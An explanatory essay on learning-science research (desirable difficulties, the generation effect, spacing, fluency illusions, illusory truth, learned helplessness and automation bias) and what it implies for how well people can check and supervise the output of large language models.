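# Desirable difficulties, the fluency illusion and learned helplessness: what research on human learning implies for human oversight of AI

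## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions or write prose and code. As people hand more work to them, schools, companies and regulators tend to rely on the same safeguard, a person who checks the output. The quality of that check depends on what the person knows and whether they use that knowledge. Psychologists studied both long before chatbots existed, and found that effort during study often improves later ability, that people overestimate what they know when studying feels easy, and that people can stop trying when trying seems to make no difference. The implications for people who supervise AI are less obvious than they seem.

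A student submits an LLM's solution to a statistics exercise, and a senior engineer approves an LLM's change to her company's code. Both have put their names on work they did not produce. If the work is wrong, what could each of them have noticed?

Whether a student can catch an LLM's mistake depends on the kind of mistake. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that an LLM wrote on statistics exams. In its feedback on a question about dog and cat ownership, the model mentioned birds and fish. Anyone who has read the question will notice that error. In six other cases, the model explained when to use two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, but left out that Spearman's suits ordinal data (data with an order but no fixed spacing, such as satisfaction ratings). A student who has not yet learned this would see no sign that anything was missing.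 The researchers assume that convincing errors do more lasting harm than silly ones, and add that a student who confidently spots an error may even learn from it.

The engineer has written this sort of code for years and, given time, could probably find most of its faults, but she may not look for them. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the shared code) from LLM agents and from people. The agents often failed to reuse existing code, so their work was more redundant. Reviewers still responded to it in more neutral or positive terms than to human work. Tone is weak evidence of what reviewers noticed, since people can be polite about code they are about to reject, but it hardly suggests that they were more suspicious of the agents' work. Giving reviewers help from an LLM doesn't settle the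 matter either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which LLM-written reviews led expert developers to find more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

### How people gain ability, and misjudge it

Performance is what a person does during practice, with whatever help is present, while learning is what remains later, without the help. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, give the example of someone new to a city who rides the bus to work every day. She learns the route, but nobody can tell until she has to drive. Overnight cramming produces the opposite pattern, a good exam result but little memory of the material afterwards. The student's mark for the LLM's solution measures his performance and shows almost nothing about his learning.

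A desirable difficulty is a condition of practice that lowers immediate performance but improves learning. A cook who has made a dish twice and then tries it without the recipe will make more mistakes that evening, but will probably know the dish better next month. Robert Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, lists several such conditions, including spreading out study sessions, mixing topics, and using tests in place of presentations. Bjork adds that many difficulties, perhaps most, are not desirable, and that a useful difficulty stops being useful when the learner lacks the knowledge to overcome it. Hiding the recipe from a cook who has never seen it, for example, would not help them learn the dish.

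The cook also benefits from the generation effect, which means that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Recalling a neighbour's name without help strengthens the memory of it more than hearing someone else say it. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) tells students that by looking up an answer they could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". The advice covers only answers the student could have worked out, and that limit matters as much as the word "desirable" does above.

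People are poor judges of their own learning because they go by how easy something feels to read, understand or recall. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and the fluency illusion is the mistake of taking it for learning. A student who rereads a chapter finds it familiar and concludes that he understands it, though it may be familiar only because he has seen the words before. A related error is to mistake ease for truth. LLMs write smooth prose whether or not the content is right, so anyone who reads their output risks making both errors.

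Learned helplessness is a failure to act, or to keep trying, after experience in which one's actions made no difference. A tenant whose landlord ignored every complaint about the boiler may not bother to ring the new landlord, who would have fixed it. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, put "made no difference" exactly. Compare the probability of an outcome given an act with its probability without that act. If

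P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act)

for everything a person could do, the person has no control over the outcome. In the original theory, animals and people learn this equality and then expect it to hold in new situations, where it may be false. Seligman and Maier, who proposed the theory, now think they had the mechanism backwards: prolonged bad experience produces passivity by itself, and what the brain learns is control. The behaviour that the term describes survives the change of explanation.

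### Relying on a machine

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool or to the surroundings. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives two everyday examples, setting a phone reminder for an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The term does not imply that offloading is good or bad. Using a shopping list is offloading, and few people mind that it keeps them from practising their memory.

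Automation bias is narrower and is always an error. Researchers call it an error of commission when a driver follows a wrong satnav instruction onto a closed road, and an error of omission when he misses a hazard because the device did not beep.

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, as when someone who spoke decent French at twenty cannot order lunch in it at fifty. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes it from never-skilling, where a person doesn't develop a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, and from mis-skilling, where a person absorbs the AI's mistakes and later reasons with them.

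*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Intervening takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A driving instructor, for example, has to know how to drive and watch the road to recognize danger, and needs a second brake pedal to stop the car. Clicking "approve" may accompany oversight, but it is not oversight in this sense. Much of the evidence concerns one component of oversight, here called unaided checking skill, which is how well a person finds a given kind of error without help from the AI or another automated checker.

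### Learner and expert

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes ability already formed, which she calls "stock", from ability still forming, which she calls "formation". Each label applies to a person in a particular domain at a particular time. An engineer learning an unfamiliar programming library is still forming her ability to use it, whatever her job title. A student who has written games since he was twelve may already have formed abilities that his lecturer lacks.

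The same point arises in medicine. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, summarizes the usual scheme, in which never-skilling threatens trainees and deskilling threatens experienced clinicians. Greengrass objects that expertise is uneven within one clinician's practice. A consultant is close to a novice when she sees a presentation that is new to her. He suggests that she is also most likely to ask the AI about such cases, which are the ones she could learn the most from. He presents this as a proposition that still needs testing.

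Fan also gives the quantities worth measuring. Let Y be the immediate output, such as the finished code or the submitted solution. Let K₀ and K₁ be what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of using it, with delayed tests and new problems included. The change in ability is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

and Y can go up while ΔK is zero or negative. Records from deployed AI systems capture Y, mostly for people whose abilities are formed. Controlled experiments capture ΔK, mostly for people whose abilities are still forming, and seldom for more than about a thousand of them. A good deal of the apparent disagreement about AI and skill comes from reading one of these as an answer to the other's question. Fan does not claim that AI is eroding skill across the population. Her claim is that nobody is measuring whether it is.

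### Four ways a human check can fail

When someone approves a faulty change, the record looks the same whatever went wrong. At least four things could have gone wrong, and they need different fixes.

The checker may never have acquired the skill. The student is in this position with Spearman's correlation, and the engineer would be with a library she has only used through an LLM. Desirable difficulties and the generation effect are relevant here because both concern how ability forms, and when an LLM produces the answer, the person has no occasion to produce it themselves. The fluency illusion then hides the missing skill, because a student who has followed a clear solution feels able to judge one.

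People can also lose a skill they have used for years. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article published by the World Economic Forum, describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them, and asks when she would lose her feel for a strategic omission. Lisanne Bainbridge raised a version of this worry about industrial automation in 1983. Memory research has found that recalling something makes it easier to recall again, so a job that requires less recall does less to maintain a skill. It is unclear how far this applies to professional skills built up over decades. A single unaided test may also not distinguish a lost skill from one that never formed. Greengrass predicts that relearning would, because a clinician who once had the skill should regain it faster than one learning it for the first time.

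The checker may also have the skill but not use it. The engineer could see that the new function duplicates an old one, but she approves the change without looking. Automation bias is the central finding here. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that the bias appears in experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Offloading contributes when the engineer even lets the model judge whether its own work is sound, which Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading. Fluency also contributes if tidy code feels like correct code. Learned helplessness may play a part too, though this is more speculative. If managers merged the code every time she objected, she might stop objecting, and might stay silent in her next job even if people there would listen. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give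 people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, and such arrangements come close to the equality of probabilities above. But the classic experiments on helplessness used electric shocks, loud noises and unsolvable anagrams, and an ignored review comment is much milder.

Finally, the work may be beyond the checker's ability. GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions. According to the World Economic Forum article, human experts with PhDs score about 65% on it. The best GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the benchmark came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. An expert who disagrees with such a model on such a question will usually be wrong. The findings on memory and persistence don't explain this failure and offer little remedy. They are mainly relevant as a warning that people learn little from a difficulty they cannot overcome. The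 research on fluency may matter more, because someone who cannot assess the content has few cues besides fluency to go on.

### Why students are an uncertain guide to supervisors

Most of the psychology, and most of the trials with LLMs, concern people who are learning. Applying the results to supervisors requires an argument, because supervising has a different aim. Students practice to improve their later ability, so a wrong answer along the way does little harm, and they may be better off for having struggled to reach it. Supervisors need to catch errors now, because an error they miss can do damage the same day.

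This reverses the value of some of the standard advice. A student's performance is a misleading measure of learning, but a supervisor's performance is itself a large part of what matters. Suppose a hospital takes an AI tool away from its radiologists one day a week, and they miss more tumours on that day. A learning researcher might see a difficulty that will improve the radiologists' skills, but patients would still have had their tumours missed. Conversely, an automated checker that helps the engineer catch more bugs makes her a better supervisor today, even if she learns nothing from it.

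The populations differ as well. Keeping a skill is a different process from building one, and guidance that helps novices can stop helping people who know the domain, or even hinder them, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Trials with students also tend to test whether participants can solve a problem alone, whereas a supervisor has to find the fault in somebody else's solution. These two abilities overlap, but they may not rise and fall together. Greengrass, who uses a trial with school pupils as an analogy for clinical work, says that researchers have not established the same effect in clinical work.

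Still, the inference has some support. Supervisors have to catch errors next year as well as today, so later ability is one of their aims. They also move into unfamiliar domains, where by Fan's definition they are learners again. The student evidence should therefore carry most weight for supervisors who are new to what they check, and less for those who have long done the work themselves.

### What "reducing oversight" can mean

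Reducing oversight can mean different changes. A company might check fewer outputs, for example by having the engineer review one pull request in ten. It might check less deeply, so that she still approves every change but reads a summary instead of the code. Or it might remove the person, as in the "lights-off" software factory in the title quoted earlier.

These changes put different things at risk. An engineer who reviews one change in ten thoroughly still practises the skill, but the other nine go through without her. If she skims all of them, a person still approves every change, but she gets little practice and may catch little. Removing her ends both the human check and her practice, at least at that point in the process. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people watch for patterns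 over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. A company can stop reviewing each change in real time and still have engineers study last month's failures, provided those engineers can recognise a failure.

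## Memory experiments: when effort improves learning and when it does not

An engineer can learn from last month's failures only if she knows enough to recognise a failure. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people learn things well enough to recall them without help, mostly using simple materials such as word pairs, short passages and trivia. The findings are solid for those materials, but they get patchier as the material becomes longer and more complicated, and so closer to what people ask LLMs to produce.

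### Generating against reading

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the folk belief that people learn by doing. They fixed the answers in advance, because participants who made up their own words might have picked ones they found easy to remember. One student would see a card reading "rapid – f", know that the rule was "synonym", and say "fast". Another would read "rapid – fast" aloud. Twenty-four students worked through 100 cards in one of these two ways, then tried to pick out the response words from among decoys. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them.

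Four more experiments extended the result to students who didn't know a test was coming, and to tests of recall. In the last one, students went through rhyming pairs such as "save – cave" five times. They recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

In the third experiment, students had a better memory for the word they had produced but not for the cue word beside it, although they needed the cue to produce anything. The fifth experiment left this less clear. If the benefit is this narrow elsewhere, a student who fills in the last line of an LLM's solution will mainly remember the last line. The students in these experiments also didn't learn anything new, since they all already knew the word "fast". Slamecka and Graf suggested, as one possible explanation, that generating a word is a kind of recall, in which people fetch it from what they already know.

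Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show a moderate benefit from generating material rather than reading it. In *The generation effect*, Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) combined 445 results from 86 studies and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations (SD). An SD is the typical spread of scores within a group, and dividing the difference between groups by it makes results from different tests comparable. With a benefit of 0.40 SD, the average person who generated the material would score higher than about 66% of those who read it.

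*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) covers 310 experiments, in which people remembered about 58% of what they generated and 48% of what they read. The advantage of generating differed between designs. It was about 14 percentage points when the same people generated some items and read others, but about 7 when separate groups did one or the other. Perhaps people who do both give more attention to the items they generate and less to those they read. A student deciding whether to write all his solutions or read an LLM's is closer to the design with separate groups, so the smaller figure is the better guide for him.

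McCurdy and colleagues also report a result that counts against the idea that effort itself improves memory. In the experiments that compared hard and easy generation tasks, both kinds gave a benefit of about 17 points, so making generation harder doesn't seem to increase the benefit.

### Testing, spacing and mixing

Recalling a passage is closer to schoolwork than completing word pairs. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short texts, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one text and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, with no feedback. They recalled about 70% of that text, so rereading exposed them to more of the material. They took the final test five minutes, two days or a week later.

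| Delay before the final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

In a second experiment, with 180 students, one group spent four periods reading a passage and got through it about 14 times. Another spent one period reading, got through it three or four times, and then took three recall tests. Five minutes later, the first group remembered more, 83% to 71%. A week later it remembered less, 40% to 61%, although its members had expected to remember more.

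Spacing means leaving a gap between study sessions. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues reviewed 317 experiments on it, but very few researchers had tested memory after a day or more. So in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts over the internet, such as that Norway is the European nation that eats the most spicy Mexican food. Participants reviewed the facts after a gap of a few minutes to 105 days, and took a final test between a week and almost a year after the review. Everyone got the same number of review questions. People recalled 64% more with the best gap than with no gap.

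The best gap between first study and review depended on when the final test came. It was about a day for a test a week after the review, and about three weeks for a test nearly a year after it. Waiting longer than the best gap lowered scores on the final test.

Interleaving means mixing different types of problem, so that pupils have to choose a method for each one. When a page covers a single topic, they know which method to use before they read any of the problems. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, found that students did far better a week after mixed practice than after practice sorted by type. Rohrer and other colleagues later tested interleaving in schools, in a trial with 787 seventh-grade pupils. On an unannounced test, pupils who had done more mixed practice scored 61% and the others 38%, according to IES, the research institute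 of the US Department of Education. The difference was 0.83 SD, a very large effect for a change in the order of homework problems. The institute's What Works Clearinghouse (2020), which vets education research, ruled that the trial met its standards without reservations.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In 1992, Bjork and Bjork proposed an explanation for why doing worse on the day could lead to doing better the next month. They distinguished two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, meaning how firmly it connects with the rest of what they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can bring it to mind right now, with the cues available. A Polish speaker who has lived abroad for years may struggle to recall a common word she knows well, because its retrieval strength has fallen while its storage strength remains high. A hotel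 guest can easily recall his room number during his stay but will forget it within a week, because its storage strength is low.

Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007), in *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process*, trace the need for a split like this to a 1966 experiment in which Tulving and Pearlstone gave people cues while they recalled lists of words sorted into categories. With the cues, people recalled words they would otherwise have missed, so what they recalled without help was a poor measure of what they had stored.

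The theory then works as follows:

1. What a person can recall at a given moment depends on retrieval strength alone.
2. Storage strength only ever grows. Retrieval strength falls as the person learns and uses other things, but it falls more slowly for items with high storage strength.
3. Studying something raises both strengths, and successfully recalling it raises them more.
4. The lower the retrieval strength at the moment of recall, the more that recall adds to storage strength.

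The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Recalling an answer that is still fresh is easy and adds little to learning, but successfully recalling a half-forgotten one adds a lot. In places, the theory goes beyond its evidence. Matuschak (2023), in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, points out that the Bjorks offered no data for the claim that other learning, rather than the passage of time, makes memories harder to recall.

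A small example makes the mechanism easier to see. The formulas are only an illustration, and the Bjorks did not propose them. Let S be storage strength, and let R be retrieval strength on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that t days after the last practice

R = S / (S + t)

and that each successful recall adds 4(1 − R) to S and brings R back up to 1. Two students read about when to use Spearman's correlation, and both start with S = 2.

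The first student recalls the rule three times that evening, ten minutes apart. R is almost 1 each time, so each recall adds almost nothing to S, which stays at about 2. Thirty days later, R is 2/32, or about 0.06.

The second student recalls the rule two days after reading it, again four days after that, and again six days later. R has dropped to 0.5 each time, so each recall adds 2 to S, which rises from 2 to 8. Thirty days after her last session, R is 8/38, or about 0.21. If R is the chance of recall, she is more than three times as likely as the first student to remember the rule then, although she has recalled it the same number of times and found it much harder than he did each time.

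This assumes that she always succeeds, which is generous at R = 0.5. Suppose instead that a failed attempt adds nothing. The expected gain from one attempt is then

R × 4(1 − R)

which is largest at R = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success is worth no more than an attempt with a nine-in-ten chance. Something like this may be why Cepeda and colleagues found that gaps can be too long. Real failures are less of a waste than the formula implies, since Kornell and colleagues found in 2009 that an unsuccessful attempt can still help people who then see the right answer. Without the answer, a person who can't recall something has little to strengthen.

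### Difficulties that do not help

Making material harder does not always improve learning. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan gave people material in hard-to-read fonts, first in a laboratory and then in high-school classes, and both times these readers remembered more than readers with clear fonts. But the finding has mostly failed to replicate. Other teams, including Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, found no benefit in similar experiments, and when Xie, Zhou and Liu pooled the studies in 2018, the average effect on recall was about zero.

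The Bjorks' theory gives no particular reason to expect a hard-to-read font to improve memory, because someone squinting at one is working to identify letters and need not recall anything. Obscured text can help, but only under narrow conditions. In the four experiments of *The Effects of Visual Masking on Recognition*, college students remembered some words better when the words were partly masked, but not rare or made-up words. The advantage also disappeared when the students spelled the words out instead of reading them.

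The benefit of generating material depends on prior knowledge in much the same way. When McCurdy and colleagues grouped the experiments by material, generating helped people remember words and helped even more with numbers. It did not help with nonwords, of which people remembered 44% whether or not they had generated them. Many technical terms may be close to nonwords for a beginner.

A more serious challenge comes from research on worked examples, which are full solutions for learners to study. If generating always won, novices should learn more from solving problems than from reading solutions, and in many experiments they learn less. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, put the contradiction down to element interactivity, which is roughly how many things a learner has to hold in mind together to understand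 any of them. Learning the French word for "table" involves very few. Rearranging

(a + b) / c = d

to find a involves all of the symbols at once, because each step changes how the rest relate. A novice who attempts this alone spends most of his working memory hunting for the next move, and has little left for noticing why the solution works. A worked example spares him the hunt. Simple material doesn't overload anyone in the first place, so there generating wins.

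In *When instructional guidance is needed* (2016), the same three researchers found, as they expected, that more guidance helped with complex material and less guidance helped with simple material. In *Relations between the worked example and generation effects* (2016), they also varied the learners' expertise, because someone who knows a domain can treat several elements as one. For example, algebra that overwhelms a twelve-year-old is a single familiar step to an engineer. This ability to combine elements is the usual explanation of the expertise reversal effect.

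It is less clear whether complexity also cancels the benefit of testing. In three experiments by Leahy, Hanham and Sweller (2015), as Matuschak summarises them, students who studied more worked examples did better on an immediate final test than students who took practice tests. But the students who only read the material in Roediger and Karpicke's study were also ahead after five minutes. When Leahy's team delayed the final test by a week, the students who had taken practice tests were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results make it plausible that testing helps less with complex material, but they are poor evidence that it does harm.

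This is fairly good news for LLMs as teachers, because a model's full solution, when correct, is a worked example, and a novice facing complicated material may do well to start with one.

The benefits also shrink in schools. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports on an ongoing repeat of Rohrer's school trial across several US states, which runs for a full year instead of half a year and uses a digital platform. Among the 813 pupils so far, those with mixed practice lead by 0.18 SD, which is just short of statistical significance. The lead in the original trial was 0.83 SD.

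*A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 62 Nigerian primary schools to a year of mixed or sorted maths practice. Mixed practice raised scores on end-of-term tests by 0.28 SD. On a test of the whole year's material, the gain was 0.03 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero. The term results had led the researchers to expect about 0.24. A desirable difficulty should help more on the later test than on the earlier ones. One possible reason it didn't is that all the pupils had weekly revision lessons and regular exams, so the comparison group also got a fair amount of spaced recall. The results also don't rule out a moderate lasting benefit.

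On the trial's term tests, the weaker pupils gained most from mixed practice. On the final test, it may even have set the stronger pupils back. This is also surprising, because if a difficulty only helps people who can overcome it, the stronger pupils should have gained most. Perhaps the stronger pupils were already choosing methods correctly and had more use for uninterrupted practice. It is hard to say in advance which learners a given difficulty will help.

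### Producing work or practising checking

The advice to generate, test and space doesn't specify what to practise. According to the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, practice helps most when it uses the same mental operations as the later task. Morris, Bransford and Franks demonstrated this in 1977 with people who judged words either by meaning or by rhyme. Those who had judged meaning did better on an ordinary memory test, while those who had judged rhyme did better on a test based on rhymes.

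Under this principle, reading sometimes works better than generating. In the experiments that McCurdy and colleagues pooled, people who generated words were better than readers at remembering details such as which source a word came from, but worse at remembering how it had looked, for example the colour of the type (54%, against 59% for readers). Readers have to look at the word, whereas people producing a synonym have to think about meaning.

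The closest evidence on checking comes from *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023), which pooled 20 studies in which people either read a text or had to reconstruct it, for instance by filling in missing letters or reordering scrambled sentences. Reconstructing the text improved test performance by 0.41 SD overall, but the benefit varied with the type of test. It was 0.60 SD when people wrote down what they remembered without cues, 0.27 SD when they had cues, and 0.03 SD on other tests, such as verifying statements or picking the right answer from a list.

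The last figure is worrying because much of a checker's work is judging whether a statement is right, but it comes from only five results on a mix of tests. With word lists, McCurdy and colleagues found that generating helped people recognise the right answer at least as much as it helped them recall it freely. For texts of more than 900 words, Schindler and Richter found a benefit of only 0.05 SD, though from just 12 results. This second weakness may matter more in practice, because LLMs often write texts longer than that.

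None of these experiments tested whether producing work trains a checker better than practice at checking does. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. One group of statistics students would write solutions to twenty problems. Another group would get twenty finished solutions, some of them faulty, mark the faults, and then find out which ones they had missed. A month later, both groups would look for faults in new solutions without help, and the experimenters would count the faults they found and the sound steps they wrongly flagged.

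Transfer-appropriate processing implies that the students who practised checking should do better overall, because they have practised the task itself. Omissions may be an exception. The LLM feedback that left out ordinal data contained nothing false for a reader to catch. To notice the gap, the reader has to think of the missing point without a cue, which is close to free recall, where reconstructing a text helped most. A misapplied formula, by contrast, is visible on the page. Students who practised writing solutions might therefore be better at spotting omissions, though worse at spotting errors. This is a guess, but the experiment above could test it.

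The checking group's feedback is important. A reviewer who approves a change and never hears of it again isn't getting the same kind of practice. Roediger and Karpicke's students benefited from tests without feedback, but they could already recall most of the passage. A reviewer who overlooks a fault has recalled nothing useful about it and doesn't know there was anything to recall. The work on interleaving also suggests giving trainees a mix of sound solutions and solutions with different faults, because a trainee who knows that every solution contains a sign error only practices looking for sign errors.

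### Predictions about people who will check AI output

The safest prediction is that a beginner who attempts each exercise before he reads the LLM's solution should remember the method better a month later than one who only reads, provided the material is within his reach. He may well do worse on a test the same afternoon. The benefit in an ordinary course is probably no larger than the laboratory average of 0.4 SD, given how the interleaving results shrank. For complicated material that is new to him, he should probably study a correct solution first and attempt the next problem without one.

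The theory implies that if an engineer stops writing code and only reviews it, her storage strength should stay where it was while her retrieval strength drops as she fills her days with other things. She would then be slow to think of the old function that a new one duplicates, but would recover quickly with a little practice. Greengrass predicts the same quick recovery for clinicians. It is unclear how many months of reviewing it would take before she misses things. The spacing experiment covered about fifteen months at most and used trivia, and a skill built up over decades may not behave like a memorized fact.

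The theory does not support making AI output harder to read in the hope that reviewers will check it better. A cluttered screen or an enforced delay might make a reviewer more careful at the time, but that would be an effect on attention, and these experiments measured memory. They are also not evidence that a harder check catches more errors. At most, the effort could leave the reviewer better prepared for a later check. The experiments also deal with what people can recall when they try, and whether a reviewer tries depends partly on how well she thinks she already understands the work.

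## Experiments on ease, confidence and belief

A student who reads an LLM's clear solution may conclude that he has learned the method and that the solution is correct. Ease of reading can distort both judgments. He can also be right about one and wrong about the other, since a correct solution may still leave him unable to solve the next problem. The judgment about learning matters most to him, because he uses it to decide when to stop studying. An engineer who reviews an LLM's code depends more on the judgment about correctness, because she needs to know whether the code works but doesn't need to remember it.

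### Judging what one has learned

Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, traced some overconfidence to the fact that people can see the answer while they study but not while they take a test. Their participants learned word pairs and predicted which second words they would recall when they saw only the first. Pairs like "cheddar – cheese" and "cheese – cheddar" look equally easy when both words are in view. On a test, though, "cheddar" brings cheese to mind at once, while "cheese" might just as well suggest mice or wine. People overestimated their recall most for pairs like "cheese – cheddar", because they couldn't set aside an answer they had already seen. Someone reading an LLM's finished solution is in the same position, because they see each line without having to come up with it themselves.

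Nelson and Dunlosky showed in 1991 that people predict their recall far more accurately if they wait a few minutes after studying and then see only the cue, without the answer. They have to try to recall the answer, and how easily they do so is good evidence of whether they will recall it later.

A good speaker can produce the same illusion. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Carpenter and colleagues filmed an instructor explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one video she stood upright and spoke fluently to the camera, and in the other she hunched over her notes and stumbled through the same script. Students who saw the fluent video expected to remember about twice as much as students who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

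In that experiment, the only harm from ease was false confidence. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found a case where students preferred the worse method. Late in an introductory physics course at Harvard, they randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or a class that worked through the same material in small groups, then swapped the groups for the next topic. Students scored about half an SD higher after the group work but rated their learning about half an SD lower. The tests came straight after class, so students could already have noticed the benefit of the effort. They apparently took the confusion and false starts of group work as signs that they weren't learning.

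Looking things up can inflate people's view of their own knowledge too. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil had some people search the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even in versions of the experiment where the search turned up nothing useful, so smooth prose can't explain the effect. They seem to have mistaken access to information for their own knowledge.

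A study of 88 students at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea seems to show that these effects carry over to LLMs. According to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, the researchers randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o at different stages of their work: understanding a concept, solving problems or reviewing answers. Students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept. Within the problem-solving group, those who usually relied heavily on AI tended to score lower but felt that they had learned more.

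Illingworth (2026), in *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, concludes that the tool causes the false confidence. The study can't establish this because the researchers randomised the stage at which students used the model, while heavy reliance was the students' own habit. Students who find the subject hard may lean on AI more, score lower because of that difficulty, and overestimate their own learning with or without a chatbot. The comparison also uses only part of a sample of 88.

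A larger experiment found no such illusion. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many problems they would solve on a short final test. On average they guessed too low, by 0.93 of a problem if they had worked without AI and by 0.53 if they had used an ordinary AI assistant. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, in a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who had practised with a chatbot did worse on the exam without realising it.

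The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. People can answer "How much did you learn?" from a feeling, but to answer "How many of these will you get right?" they have to think about what they can do. If so, a teacher would learn more from asking the second question. But nobody seems to have compared the two directly among people using LLMs.

### Judging whether something is true

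People also use ease to judge whether a statement is correct. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Students rated the statements that appeared every time as more likely to be true with each repetition, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues pooled the research in 2010 and found an average effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

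The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 without repeating any statements. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to call the easy-to-read ones true.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues tested whether knowing the facts protects people from this effect. They used false statements that many people could correct, such as one that gave "sari" as the name for the pleated skirt that Scots wear. Repeating the statements raised their truth ratings even among people who could name the kilt when asked. The shift was modest, but it shows that people don't always consult what they know before they judge a sentence.

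However, they can be prompted to do so. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh reported in 2020 that repetition had no such effect on people who had rated each statement's accuracy when they first saw it, provided they knew the relevant facts. Rating accuracy didn't protect people who didn't know the facts. This fits the distinction between a checker who lacks a skill and one who has it but doesn't use it. A reviewer who reads an LLM's code change to look for errors should be less likely to be misled than one who reads it to learn what it does, but only if she knows the code.

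The experiments used single sentences of trivia, so applying them to code review is an extrapolation. Still, the same claim often appears several times in an LLM's code change. If the LLM is wrong about what a function returns, the mistake may appear in the summary, a comment and a test name, so the engineer may read the false claim three times before she gets to the code.

### Longer answers and higher confidence

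Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell an LLM's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

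The more useful measure for oversight is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this as the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached participants.

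In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

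Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions they gave the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%). They tended to be impressed by explanations rather than check them, whereas an expert might use the extra words to find the faulty step. The questions were also unusually hard for the models, which got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so a trusting reader would be wrong less often. That would reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't make the reader better at spotting the remaining errors.

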